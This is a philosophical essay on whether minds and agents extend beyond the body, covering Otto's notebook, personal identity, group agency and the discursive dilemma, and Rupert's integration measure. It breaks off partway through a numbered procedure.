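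This answer is consistent, but it sets a much lower bar for agency than Baker does, since a chess program would meet it. It also makes the comparison with physics look less apt, because a person's story about himself can be one of the causes of what he does, while a chair has no such story that could affect its centre of gravity. For example, a man who thinks of himself as someone who keeps his promises may keep one for that reason. The philosopher David Velleman has argued against Dennett along these lines that a self that guides conduct in this way is not a fiction.

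Collins objected to the comparison too. Dennett distinguishes abstract objects from things that scientists infer before anyone can observe them, as they once inferred atoms. Collins thinks the self may be something of the second kind, and that we know too little about matter to rule this out. Clark answered that he rules nothing out but is waiting for a good reason to start looking. The only reasons Collins had were the asymmetry between people and their tools and the power of the group over the individual. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* avoids fictionalism in a less exotic way, by treating selfhood as a real property of a whole organism or artifact that is organized in the right way. This view seems to suit Clark better than Dennett's account does, because an organization can be real without being located in any one part. It would also suit Dennett's comparison of the brain to a termite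 colony, since the colony is real although no termite runs it.

*Natural-Born Cyborgs* also borrows Dennett's 1984 suggestion that the self consists of whatever a person can control. In a passage Heersmink quotes, Clark takes this to mean whatever we experience as being under our direct control, and he welcomes the idea because it allows for selves that are partly artificial. Heersmink gives the example of Jim Ewing, an amputee whose bionic leg exchanges signals with the muscles in what remains of his own leg. Ewing said that "the robot became part of me" and that this happened quickly. Direct control works well as a test for the leg, but it fits badly with ecological control. A person does not directly control the swing of her legs as she walks, or the process by which she recalls that six sevens are forty-two. If the self includes only what she directly controls, it excludes most of her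 brain and shrinks as Clark and Chalmers warned it would.

### Whether willpower can include outside props

Perhaps people have much less direct control, even over their own minds, than they suppose. Philosophers have debated this in connection with willpower. Someone who wants to save a cake until tomorrow can lock the fridge and give a friend the key, or leave it unlocked and resist. Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson argued in 2010 that the will extends to props like the locked fridge because they do the same job as inner strength. Fabio Paglieri replied in 2012 that props and willpower are two different means to the same end. Willpower takes effort, runs out, improves with training and leaves a person free to change course. Odysseus, tied to the mast so that he can safely listen to the Sirens, needs no effort to withstand any temptation, but he won't get better at it with practice, and he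 can't free himself if the ship starts to sink.

Vierkant (2014), in *Mental Muscles and the Extended Will*, agrees with Paglieri about the earlier argument but defends the extended will in another way, by arguing that willpower isn't direct control either. He starts from Richard Holton's account of resolutions and the case of a woman who drives to a pub having resolved to stay within the legal alcohol limit. Once she is near the limit, she thinks of excuses, such as that the drive is short and the roads are quiet. Holton thinks she struggles to keep herself from weighing these against her resolution at all. He rejects the view that her resolution is just one more reason to weigh and that she does whatever the weighing favours, which would leave no room for a struggle. As the evening goes on she tires, lets herself reconsider, and orders another drink. Vierkant supports this with Roy Baumeister's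 finding that self-control tires like a muscle. Large replications in many laboratories have since found little or no such effect, which weakens the explanation of why she gives in, but not the account of what she was doing until then.

On this account, she was managing her own mind. Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes managerial control, in which people act on their attitudes as they might act on anything else, from evaluative control, in which an attitude simply follows a person's judgment of the reasons. Vierkant classes willpower as managerial control, along with the locked fridge. He tests this view on an imagined man called Karl, who enjoys pictures of torture, knows that this is vile, and cannot will the enjoyment away, though therapy could cure him. If willpower is also indirect, Karl's lack of direct control over his feelings does not excuse him, even though we are tempted to think it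 does. Vierkant concludes that the case for an extended will is even stronger than the case for extended cognition.

His argument supports Clark's, because if resisting temptation unaided is already a matter of arranging one's own mind, a person who relies on props has not given up some purer form of self-command. But it doesn't make the rope part of Odysseus, who uses it as he might use any other rope. It also leaves out the difference that matters most for rational agency, which is that the woman in the pub can reconsider if she smells smoke, whereas the rope holds just as tightly when there is an excellent reason to let go. Odysseus would have done better to tell his crew to untie him if the ship began to sink, which would have been much more like willpower. How far a prop lets a person respond to new reasons seems more important here than whether it is inside or outside the body.

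### Clark's changes of view

Clark has not always been confident that the self extends. In 1997 he asked whether the self leaks out into the world along with the mind, and answered "Yes and No", in a passage that Harris quotes. His answer was no because what a person is conscious of depends on the individual brain, and yes because conscious episodes are only snapshots of a self that develops over time. In their 1998 paper, he and Chalmers kept the second answer and dropped the first. Clark (2000), in *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, said more cautiously that it was getting harder to tell where the world stops and the person begins. By 2003 he held that people just are coalitions. In his 2008 exchange with Collins, he described the agent as something that coalitions realize, and called the whole matter "extremely murky."

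Clark's recent writing on artificial intelligence does little to clear this up. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he says it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that absorb non-biological resources, which leaves human beings as the builders. He also worries, according to New Scientist, that people who extend themselves with generative AI become vulnerable if a power cut or cyberattack makes the service unavailable. On the coalition view, an outage would remove part of the person, but someone who thinks of the service as a tool has the same reason to worry. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Clark says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind when it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows, although a coalition of equals would not have a core.

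The negative answer given in 1997 has held up better than the 1998 paper suggests. In 2009 Clark argued that the machinery of consciousness is probably still in the head, even if the machinery of thought extends beyond it. If so, the coalition that gets Otto to 53rd Street includes his notebook, but the notebook is not part of whatever is conscious of going there.

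## The view that the mind extends but the agent does not

Someone can accept that Otto's notebook is part of his memory and still hold that the agent who goes to the museum is Otto alone, not Otto and the notebook together. Several philosophers defend this middle position. Chalmers unintentionally illustrates it in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* (2019) when he recalls how he and Clark wrote their paper. The work was spread over two philosophers, handwritten comments and computer files, but he adds that Clark was "an individual at the core" who started the process and bears the main responsibility for it.

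Most defenders of this position extend the mind further than Baker does. She allows that Otto's notebook carries some of the subpersonal processing behind his belief, while they allow that part of the belief itself may be in the notebook. They agree with her that this does not extend the agent, but few of their reasons depend on her account of persons, and some conflict with it.

### The feeling of being the source of an action

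Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, considers a system made up of one human being and a device that has no intentions of its own. She asks whether the whole system could be an autonomous agent, meaning one that governs what it does. She grants that the device can help to make up the beliefs and intentions on which the person acts, and even the person's sense of who they are. Her answer is still no, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

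1. An autonomous agent must be able to experience itself as the source of its actions.
2. This requires phenomenal consciousness (there must be something it is like to be the agent) and intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things and understand them.
3. In a system of one human being and a device, only the human being has these.
4. So only the human being is an autonomous agent.

A woman who lifts a heavy suitcase feels that she is the one lifting it and that it takes effort. Tomczyk uses two suggestions from the philosopher Tim Bayne to explain why agency should require this kind of feeling. One is that a system that did not experience itself making plans could not make them or keep track of carrying them out. The other is that the feeling lets agents know what they are doing, so that they can reflect on whether they are acting rationally and succeeding. The first suggestion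 is doubtful, since a car's navigation program keeps track of a route and revises it, presumably without feeling anything. The second is more plausible, but it shows only that the feeling is useful.

Tomczyk mentions that addicts may experience their actions as caused by desires they can't control. Such addicts seem to lack autonomy. But an addict who finds a dealer and haggles over the price is certainly acting, and for reasons, so an argument about autonomy does not settle who or what can act.

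Tomczyk uses a different test for action as such, which she illustrates with research on wheelchairs controlled by brain signals. Suppose a user intends to move forward, but an error makes the chair's computer take over, and by luck it drives exactly where the user meant to go. Following the philosopher Myles Brand, she denies that the user moved the chair, because the intention was not the immediate cause of the movement. Otto passes this test, since his notebook never takes control of his movements. But the test concerns only what an intention causes, so it does not rule out an intention partly made up of a device, which Tomczyk has already granted is possible.

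The feeling of being an agent also does not clearly favour the view that the agent is the human being without the device. Neil Harbisson, who sees only in monochrome, has a device implanted in the bone at the back of his skull that turns colours into sounds. Tomczyk reports that he feels it to be part of his body. If his sense of what he is settled the matter, the device would be part of the agent. She could reply that such feelings are often wrong, and Heersmink describes how people can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own. If so, the feeling of being an agent is evidence that an agent is present but little evidence of where that agent ends.

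*I Act Therefore I Live?* suggests that whether an extended system is an agent depends largely on which notion of agency one starts from. It compares a notion based on intentions with the enactivist one. Enactivists explain minds through the activity of living things, and they base agency on autopoiesis, a system's continual production and maintenance of itself. The paper argues that a human-machine system or a group could be an autonomous agent only in the enactivist sense. Otto and his notebook would be an unpromising candidate even in that sense, because together they do not produce or repair the notebook as a body does its tissues.

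### Why consciousness might stay inside

Tomczyk's third step relies on Chalmers, who still favours the extended mind thesis but doubts that consciousness extends. Chalmers begins his explanation with Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it when engineers connect her brain to a silicon circuit outside her head. He points out that Adams, Aizawa and Rupert all accept that thinking could extend in this way, but deny that it extends to things people look at and handle, such as Otto's notebook. He therefore proposes restating the extended mind thesis to cover only outside things that a person interacts with through the senses and movement.

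He and Clark used to explain the absence of extended consciousness by saying that consciousness needs access to a great deal of information at once, more than perception could supply. Karina Vold objected that an enormous amount of information reaches the eye and that the drastic reduction comes afterwards. Chalmers now agrees with her and thinks that what consciousness needs is *direct* access. On his view, a conscious state carries information that is directly available for global control, that is, for guiding reasoning and behaviour in general. The address in the notebook has to pass through three stages before Otto can use it:

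1. Light carries it from the page to his eye.
2. Nerve signals carry it from the eye to the visual cortex.
3. Further signals carry it from the visual cortex to the parts of the brain that control what he does.

The brain states that underlie Otto's conscious experience have only part of the third stage left to go through. A belief that someone is not currently thinking about can have more left to go through. When Inga recalls the address, it first becomes conscious and then available to guide her actions. Chalmers thinks that perception could make the address conscious for Otto, so the notebook can hold his belief without being part of his experience.

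Vold anticipated this argument too. She points out that we don't think glasses make sight less direct, and asks why other equipment should. Chalmers replies that she is comparing two ways of getting information from the environment, with glasses and without, whereas he is comparing information in the environment with information already in the brain. The reply seems fair, but Chalmers doesn't consider his argument conclusive, since an opponent could deny that consciousness needs direct availability. He offers it as an explanation for people who already doubt that consciousness extends because they know of no convincing case, but Tomczyk needs it to do more than that.

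Chalmers's boundary can also extend beyond the body. If a circuit across the room took over the work of the brain areas that underlie consciousness and communicated with the rest of the brain by radio, he would count it as part of the basis of consciousness. Tomczyk concludes that only the human organism has agency, but his argument excludes only things that people use by perceiving them. Baker would draw a different boundary, since her rule about permanent attachment excludes the distant circuit.

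Even if consciousness depends on the brain alone, something can be part of a conscious agent without being part of what makes that agent conscious. Otto's feet contribute nothing to the basis of his consciousness, and on Chalmers's account neither does the light-sensitive tissue in his eyes, yet both are part of Otto. The same might be true of his notebook. Tomczyk says that the inner processes responsible for conscious reflection are so crucial that they fix the boundary of autonomous agency. Taken strictly, that would put the boundary somewhere inside the skull. To include the feet and leave out the notebook, she needs another reason, such as that the feet belong to a living body, and this reason has nothing to do with consciousness.

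Critics of the middle position also object that much of what agents do never becomes conscious. A driver, for example, may change gear during a conversation without noticing. *Re Technology and the Future of Persons* suggests that even within one human being, intentions can arise in processes too low-level for us to call them Otto, and asks why they could not also arise partly in a computer program. Tomczyk can answer that the driver is *able* to attend to what she is doing, which is all that Tomczyk's first step requires. But a system that includes Otto might be said to have this ability too, because Otto has it.

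Brie Gertler, in *Overextending the Mind?* (2007), avoids these problems by defining the self much more narrowly. She argues that the self, in the sense that matters for explaining what people do and telling one person from another, consists only of occurrent states, those that a person is in at the moment. This excludes the notebook, but it also excludes the person's standing beliefs, as Clark and Chalmers warned. Such a self does seem too narrow for a rational agent, which has to correct its beliefs when they conflict and is seldom thinking of both when the conflict arises.

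### Whether Otto could become a hybrid

Harris argues from what it takes to remain the same person over time. Suppose Otto starts using his notebook in March. In February he is a man with a failing memory, and by June he and the notebook form the kind of system Clark and Chalmers describe. If Otto has become extended, the hybrid in June must be the same person as the man in February. Harris goes through the main accounts of personal identity and finds no plausible one on which they are the same person.

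On an account usually credited to John Locke, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later person remembers the earlier one's experiences. This would suit Clark and Chalmers, since the hybrid has Otto's memories. But if surgeons divided someone's brain and put the halves into two new bodies, two people might wake up remembering the same life. They can't both be the original person, because they are two different people. Derek Parfit therefore described an improved test, on which one person continues as another if overlapping chains of memories and other mental links connect them, the links have the right kind of cause, and the chain does not branch.

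Harris argues that extension always produces a branch. In June the hybrid exists, but so does a human being who still forgets things and has to read them in a notebook. Both are continuous with the Otto of February, so by Parfit's test the hybrid is not Otto. Other accounts give the same result. If identity lies in a coherent life story, the story connects February's Otto to both of them. Heersmink, who thinks that photographs and digital records can be part of a narrative self, concedes that a reduced core self would survive without them, which Harris takes to confirm that there are two candidates. If identity lies in the continued existence of a brain, the hybrid and the human being share one. The same branching occurs in every case of extension, because a hybrid can exist only as long as the organism in it does.

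The argument proves too much. As Harris acknowledges in a note, Parfit's condition also implies that the *human being* in June is not the Otto of February. Otto would then have ceased to exist when he came to rely on his notebook, which nobody believes. The same reasoning would also imply that people cannot acquire new parts of any kind. A woman who receives a cochlear implant would branch into a hearing person with the implant and a deaf person made up of everything else. The natural reply is that there is only one person after the operation, and the rest of her body is not a second one. But Clark can say the same about Otto. The branching argument works only if there are already two subjects in June, which is what the two sides disagree about.

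Harris gives a better argument in reply to an objection. Robert Nozick held that when several later candidates compete, the earlier person continues as whichever is the closest continuation. One could object that Otto's closest continuation is the hybrid, because it preserves more of his memories. Harris replies that the human being is a strong candidate too. He still has to remember to carry the notebook, and to remember why it matters and how to use it. He also shares the forgetfulness of the Otto of February, while the hybrid has a far better memory. Harris admits that this isn't decisive, since keeping the same memories might matter more than keeping the same ability to remember, but his view at least allows Otto to survive buying a notebook.

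### Whose belief is in the notebook?

Even if the address in the notebook is a belief, it might not be Otto's. Kengo Miyazono raised this possibility in 2017, using a reply to John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in it by following rules for matching symbols. He concluded that following such rules is not enough for understanding. Many functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, reply that the person does not understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and the stored symbols, does. Miyazono argued that these functionalists should likewise attribute the belief about 53rd Street to the system of Otto and the notebook, not to Otto alone.

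Milojevic (2018), in *Extended mind, functionalism and personal identity*, answers that the two cases differ. Otto's beliefs produced the entries in his notebook, and his wishes still guide what the hybrid does, whereas the beliefs of the person in the room have nothing to do with the answers that come out of it. She concludes that the hybrid is Otto at a later time. But she thinks a new subject might replace the old one if joining someone to a machine cut off all access to their earlier memories, as happens to the policeman in the film *RoboCop* before he starts to remember his past.

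Harris rejects her conclusion about Otto but does not deny that there are hybrid subjects. He suggests that damaging a device might be an assault on the hybrid but not on the human being. This makes his view hard to use in support of the middle position. If a hybrid of Otto and his notebook has beliefs, and those beliefs help steer a body to 53rd Street, it is hard to see why the hybrid is not an agent. Harris would have shown that Otto does not extend, but an extended agent with Otto as a part might still be walking to the museum.

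### How many thinkers walk to the museum?

Such crowding is at the centre of an objection by Olson, in *The Extended Self* (2011). He asks what follows about Otto if his mental states do extend, and finds that less follows than Clark and Chalmers supposed. Milojevic sets out the argument that he attributes to them:

1. Otto's mind extends as far as his mental states do.
2. Otto is his mind.
3. So Otto extends as far as his mental states do.

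Olson thinks "mind" means Otto's mental states in the argument's first line and the thing that has those states in the second. The argument would succeed only if a thinker were a bundle of mental states. Milojevic calls this a false dilemma, and asks why anyone would call a state mental if it lies outside the mind. Her question is a good one, but it concerns only the first line, and the second has separate problems. *The embodied, relational self* (2022) considers the view that a self includes relations to other people and parts of the body, and argues that, if so, even an extended mind could not be the same thing as the self.

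The extended Otto would also have some strange parts. Harris observes that if the notebook is part of Otto, its front cover is too, since parts of parts are normally parts of the whole. If Otto leaves the notebook on a café table, part of him stays there. A defender could perhaps get used to this, but it is harder to accept that Otto would no longer be a human organism, since organisms don't have paper parts. Olson, an animalist who holds that each of us is a human animal, calls this a "momentous implication".

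The organism still exists, however. It has Otto's brain, its eyes read the address and its legs do the walking. If it believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before it looks up the address, there are two believers, Otto and the organism, where we expected one. Worse, the organism then has an extended belief without having the notebook as a part, so Otto's having the belief is no reason to think that he is any larger than the organism. If the organism does not believe it, Clark and Chalmers cannot explain why Otto has the belief and the organism lacks it, because the organism uses the notebook exactly as Otto does, and on their account this use makes the entry a belief. Harris, referring to Olson, uses this point against the suggestion that two Ottos existed all along and only one of them became extended in March.

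There are ways to avoid counting two thinkers, but they require substantial further claims. Olson considers Peter Geach's thesis that things are never simply the same, but only the same object, the same person, and so on. Otto and the organism might then be different material objects but the same psychological being, so there would be only one thinker. A defender could also borrow from Baker, who faces a similar problem even without extended minds because she distinguishes persons from their bodies. Animalists reply, as Hershenov (2020) explains, that if the person can use the brain to think, so can the animal, which again makes two thinkers. Baker can answer that the organism only borrows its first-person perspective from the person. If that answer works for Baker, it is not obvious why someone who thinks that Otto is larger than his organism could not use it too.

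Animalists also have trouble counting thinkers. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* discusses the thinking-parts problem. If an animal thinks because it has a working brain, the brain seems to have as good a claim to be a thinker as the animal does. Some philosophers accept this and identify the person with a small thinking part of the animal, perhaps the cerebrum. Extra thinkers are therefore not a problem only for the view that Otto is extended. Olson's objection shows only that an extended belief does not require an extended believer.

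### A wide belief in a narrow person

Robert Wilson builds his version of the middle position on that idea. In a passage from 2004 that Heersmink quotes, Wilson says that a belief can have a "wide realization", a physical basis that includes things outside the believer, and still belong to the individual. On his view, individuals are people and other organisms, which hold together and persist through space and time. These individuals form beliefs, feel emotions and wonder what will happen next. Otto therefore believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he looks it up, and part of that belief is in his notebook, but Otto himself does not extend beyond his skin.

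A man's debt may consist partly of a contract in a bank's files although he does not extend into the bank, and his mind might likewise extend beyond him. One might object that a debt is a social status, while a belief is supposed to be part of what moves him. Wilson also has to reject the common assumption, which Milojevic discusses, that whatever has a mental property also has the physical properties that realize it. Milojevic is more puzzled by Wilson and Lenart's 2014 claim that even the memories that make someone the person she is can be partly outside her or shared with a group, although her boundaries stay where they were. But being her mother's daughter may also be central to who a woman is, even though her mother is not part of her.

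Tomczyk gives a different reason for separating the believer from the belief's physical basis. She suggests that a self is a higher-level property of a physical system and occupies no space, so it makes little sense to call it internal or external. If she is right, it makes equally little sense to say that the agent is confined to the human body. Her view works only if the agent is Wilson's organism, which has a location.

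Heersmink defends the extended self by replying that Wilson and Baker are talking about the subject of experience, and that neither he nor Clark and Chalmers ever claimed that this subject extends. On this reading the disagreement largely disappears, because Otto's system of beliefs can extend while the subject of his experience does not. But Clark and Chalmers also wrote that *agents* are spread into the world, and a system of beliefs does not perform actions such as walking or making promises. If Heersmink's reply is the best one available, the claim about agents still has no defence.

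Wilson's version also handles Otto's reasons better than one that assigns the belief to a hybrid of Otto and his notebook. For Otto to go to 53rd Street because he believes the museum is there, the belief has to be his. If it belongs to the hybrid, as Miyazono says, and we add that only Otto acts, then Otto acts on what he learns when he opens the notebook, and the belief that was in it beforehand explains nothing he does. Someone could avoid this by denying that there is a hybrid subject, but then the belief would belong to nobody in particular. That is a serious problem, because there would be no one to hold it true or to give it up when the museum moves. It would be simpler to say that the notebook is part of how Otto remembers, and that he had no belief about the street until he looked.

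That simpler view is very close to Baker's. Wilson differs from her about the mind, because he puts part of a personal-level belief in the notebook, and about what the agent is. He and Olson take the agent to be an organism, while Baker holds that the organism only constitutes the agent, who could survive with a wholly artificial body. She can therefore easily accept implants as parts of the agent. They are awkward for an animalist, who has to say either that an animal can have electronic parts or that a child's cochlear implant is not part of the child. Tomczyk is closer to Baker in making the agent's own point of view decisive, but the feeling of authorship she appeals to is less demanding than Baker's requirement that agents be able to think of themselves as themselves. Heersmink describes a minimal self, which newborn babies presumably have, with a sense of agency but no capacity to reflect.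 To get from that feeling to an autonomous agent, Tomczyk has to add reflection and self-government, and she then requires much the same abilities as Baker.

Wilson's description of individuals is also compatible with extended agents. He says individuals are "relatively cohesive", and that it is individuals who form beliefs "in the actual world". Otto and his notebook are not very cohesive, since he can leave it on a table and walk away. But cohesion, like the integration Baker asks for, comes in degrees, and Wilson's description does not rule out that a person and a device, or several people, could be cohesive enough to count as one individual.

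## The view that a distributed system is an agent if it is unified in its reasoning

The philosopher Carol Rovane proposes that an agent is unified by its reasoning. Cohesion alone is not enough, since a brick wall and a flock of geese are cohesive but are not rational agents. If Rovane is right, the location and material of an agent's parts do not matter in themselves, and an agent could be larger or smaller than a human being.

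### Rovane on rational unity

Rovane argues in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998) that a person exists where there is a commitment to achieve overall rational unity within a rational point of view. A rational point of view is a set of thoughts that someone ought to take into account together when deciding what to do. Rovane concludes that several human beings could make up one group person, and that one human being could contain several persons.

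Rovane (2014) describes what the commitment involves in *Group Agency and Individualism*. An agent has to remove contradictions among its beliefs, rank the things it values, identify its options, and work out from all its thoughts together which option is best. No agent manages this completely, and people often act without deliberating at all. But someone who accepts the standard can see a lapse as a mistake, and other people can sensibly ask for an explanation. Otto meets the condition if he treats two conflicting addresses as something to put right, even if he never does.

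Rovane distinguishes this deliberative point of view from the point of view of consciousness and from the bodily point of view from which an animal perceives and moves. She thinks that human beings acquire the latter two by growing up, whereas a deliberative point of view arises only through deliberating. She therefore holds that there are no natural persons, and that every agent is "a product of effort and will". Tomczyk ties autonomous agency to consciousness, and Baker confines the agent to the body, but Rovane thinks that an agent's boundaries don't have to match those of a consciousness or a body.

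Rovane's main example of a group agent is the Manhattan Project. The general in charge wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet, and told them not to arrive with conclusions to defend. He wanted them to pool their findings and work out what these jointly implied. None of them could have done this alone, because some did not know of the others' findings and some disagreed with them. Rovane concludes that they deliberated as a single agent. Baker, who denied that a brainstorming session turns Tom, Dick and Harry into an individual, would presumably deny that the scientists became one. On Rovane's view, the three men are only three agents if each argues for his own idea, but they also form a group agent if they pool what they know and commit themselves to whatever follows from it. She says in *Why do individuals matter?* (2006)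 that joint endeavours achieve the unity of an individual person "in degree".

Rovane applies this view even to her own philosophy department at Columbia University. When the department revised its requirements for the doctorate, she wanted none beyond the dissertation, while her colleagues variously wanted foreign languages, logic, history and examinations. The department had to weigh all these proposals together and keep its reasons consistent. For instance, if a language requirement is useless unless it demands real proficiency, the department had to consider whether the same is true of logic. Rovane claims that while she helped to work this out, some of the thinking in her head was the department's and literally not hers. She calls this rational fragmentation.

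Fragmentation would avoid the crowding that Olson found in the extended Otto, because each piece of deliberation would belong to only one agent. But it would also mean that some of what people think in a staff meeting is not their own thought, which few of them would accept. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists felt they had to leave for reasons of conscience, which suggests that they had never stopped judging their work from their own points of view. Rovane replies that when people withdraw to avoid personal guilt, the group can carry on behaving badly, so we need a way to hold the group itself responsible. That is a good reason to want groups to be answerable, but it does not show that the scientists' thoughts belonged to another agent.

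Rovane holds that a point of view literally takes up the space its thoughts take up. If Clark and Chalmers are right that the address in the notebook is one of Otto's beliefs, and if he ought to take it into account, then the agent seems to extend into the notebook. This is a better argument for extended agents than the one Clark and Chalmers gave. Olson objected that they needed to treat a thinker as a bundle of mental states, and Rovane accepts something close to that, since she takes a person to be a set of thoughts bound together by norms of reasoning.

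The argument depends on which thoughts Otto ought to take into account. Bayne (2000), in a review also titled *The Bounds of Agency*, objects that Rovane's account of this is circular. According to Rovane, a thought is mine if I ought to reconcile it with my other thoughts. But I have no duty to resolve all my disagreements with other people, so I need to know which thoughts are mine before I know which ones to reconcile. Bayne adds that a tune running through someone's head usually has no bearing on any decision, so on this account it would belong to nobody.

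This circularity matters for Otto's notebook. If a woman reads two newspapers that give different opening hours for the museum, she has good reason to find out which is right, but the conflict does not make her inconsistent. The question is whether two different addresses for the museum in Otto's notebook would make Otto inconsistent. Rovane could answer that considerations enter a point of view when someone recognizes them as things to take into account together. That would exclude an entry Otto has not yet reread, but it would also seem to exclude Inga's memory of the address before she recalls it.

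### The discursive dilemma

Christian List and Philip Pettit also believe in group agents, but they think the members remain agents too. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, they count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and can act to change things when the two don't match. A simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright can meet these conditions. Meeting them is harder for a group, which has to form its beliefs and aims from those of its members and keep them reasonably consistent over time.

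Legal scholars discovered why this is hard by studying courts. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) illustrate the problem, which they had earlier named the doctrinal paradox, with a case of breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives the votes of three judges as follows:

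| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons impeccably. The majority, however, accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

The court can let all three majorities stand, in which case the defendant wins and the court's views contradict each other. It can vote only on the premises and infer the conclusion, in which case the defendant loses even though two judges would find for the defendant. Or it can keep the verdict and give up a premise, for example by holding that there was no contract even though two judges found that there was one. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions. Such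 a group can't follow its members' opinions on every question and also guarantee that its own views are consistent.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee consistent verdicts if it treats all judges alike, treats all propositions alike, and decides every question. The contract case shows why. Under such a rule, the court's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it. Suppose two judges accept that there was a contract, two that there was a breach, and two that the defendant is *not* liable. The rule must then give the same verdict on all three propositions. If the court accepts them all, it contradicts the law. If it rejects them all, it holds that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which also contradicts the law. To guarantee consistency, the court must give some questions priority over others, favour some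 judges, or leave something undecided.

Groups that rarely discuss their reasons face the same problem over time. Their members may decide a series of issues by majority vote, each member voting for private reasons, until an issue comes up that the group's earlier decisions already settle. The group then has to choose between holding a new vote and staying consistent with those decisions. Pettit says that groups that choose consistency "collectivize" reason.

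This can be called reasoning by the group, even though people do all the voting, because the group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit's example of three workers who own their company shows this better than the court does. They are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution, and they agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. The first doubts that the measure would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss, so each opposes the sacrifice. Yet each condition has two votes out of three, so if the group votes on the conditions and draws its conclusion from the results, it will make the sacrifice.

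The decision follows from other things the group has accepted. It can't be a summary of the members' opinions about the sacrifice, because they all hold the opposite opinion. Anyone who wants to reverse it has to change the group's position on one of the conditions. Pettit thinks this makes such groups subjects in their own right, even if they have no collective consciousness. If he is right, Tomczyk's requirement of felt authorship is too demanding, at least for rational agency.

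Rovane agrees that groups can be agents but thinks List and Pettit are wrong to look for a group's reasoning in its votes, because people who vote the same way often do so for different reasons. If Columbia's philosophy department had voted on its requirements, the director of graduate studies could have explained them to a student only by saying that a majority wanted them. List and Pettit recommend remedies such as straw polls and a careful ordering of votes. Rovane replies that if a group's stated reasons really govern its later decisions, it is deliberating rather than merely adding up opinions. Rovane seems right about the department, but this view makes group agents much rarer than Pettit supposes.

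Others doubt that the dilemma reveals any new agents. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no discontinuity between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the theory is a guide to designing institutions but not to what exists. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, point out that many real courts don't have to resolve the dilemma. In the Canadian case *R. v. Parranto*, nine judges produced four opinions, supported by four, two, two and one judges. Three of the opinions agreed on the outcome, so the case had a clear result although no set of reasons had a majority. Since the court publishes every opinion, the judges' views on the separate questions can still influence the law. Rich and Knowlton still regard courts as group agents, but with a looser kind of agency. Such a court may rule against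 a litigant without having any reasons of its own, only those of individual judges.

### Whether Otto and his notebook correct themselves

Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, apply a similar standard to Otto. (This is Zed Adams, not the Fred Adams who raised the coupling objection.) They compare him with Nat, who jumps off a platform on a bungee cord. Nobody could explain how Nat's body moves without mentioning the cord, or how the cord moves without mentioning his body, but none of his thinking takes place in the cord. Anyone who claims that some of Otto's thinking takes place in his notebook needs to explain how the notebook differs from the cord.

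Adams and Maher begin with an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. Someone who believes that all frogs eat insects and that Fido is a frog is likely to form the belief that Fido eats insects, whereas nothing much happens when the same two sentences are written on a sheet of paper. Haugeland calls this semantic activity, in which symbols change in ways that fit their meanings. Since a calculator's symbols do this too, Adams and Maher add that a system thinks only if it takes responsibility for its own claims. It must give up claims that turn out to be false, revise its methods when they keep producing false claims, and be prepared to abandon its whole way of doing things if its successes turn out to be accidental. They do not require it to have a self-model.

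Adams and Maher then tell a longer story about Otto. His notebook lists the museum's address as 11 East 53rd Street, but he can't find it there. He phones the museum, learns that the address is 11 *West* 53rd Street, and corrects the entry. Later he notices that the notes he makes when drunk mislead him. One recommends a restaurant that someone had warned him against. He tries to take more care when drunk, but this doesn't help, so he has to look for another policy. Finally he develops Parkinson's disease, and his hands shake so much that he can't read his own writing, so he gives up keeping a notebook. They conclude that Otto and his notebook together criticize themselves at all three levels, whereas Nat and his cord have no claims to criticize.

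The obvious objection is that Otto does all the criticizing. The reply is that the notebook still determines where he goes, just as Inga's memory does for her. The notebook takes no responsibility by itself, but neither does Inga's memory, which we still count as part of her mind.

This reply answers one reason for excluding the notebook but gives little reason to include it. A librarian might correct her catalogue, change the rules for making entries when errors keep recurring, and eventually replace the whole system with a better one. She does everything that Otto does, but hardly anyone would call the catalogue part of her. Adams and Maher might say that it is part of a larger mind, since they suggest in a note that a city could take responsibility for a road that shows people the way. But then we could no longer use their test to tell which outside things belong to a particular person.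 Otto's last decision is also awkward for them. When he gives up the notebook, the extended system ends, and Otto has to live with the result. A system could perhaps decide to end itself, as a company does when its shareholders vote to dissolve it. In Otto's case, though, it is much more natural to say that a man has stopped using a notebook.

### Rupert's measure of integration

Adams and Maher admit that they have no account of how the different parts of a cognitive system contribute to the whole. In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) proposes a measure for identifying those parts. He thinks that human intelligence is flexible because many mechanisms can work together in different combinations on different tasks. The measure is meant to detect this cooperation whether the mechanisms are inside or outside the body.

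Take one kind of intelligent behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, and any set of two or more mechanisms that have contributed to the person's behaviour. Divide the set into two groups, X and Y. The measure uses the probability that X contributes, given that Y does:

P(X | Y) = (number of episodes in which both X and Y contribute) ÷ (number of episodes in which Y contributes)

One calculates this for every way of dividing every such set, and for every kind of behaviour. A set of *n* mechanisms gives 2ⁿ − 2 probabilities, so four mechanisms and all their subsets already give fifty for a single kind of behaviour. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

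1. Rank all the probabilities and look for a gap between the high ones and the low ones.
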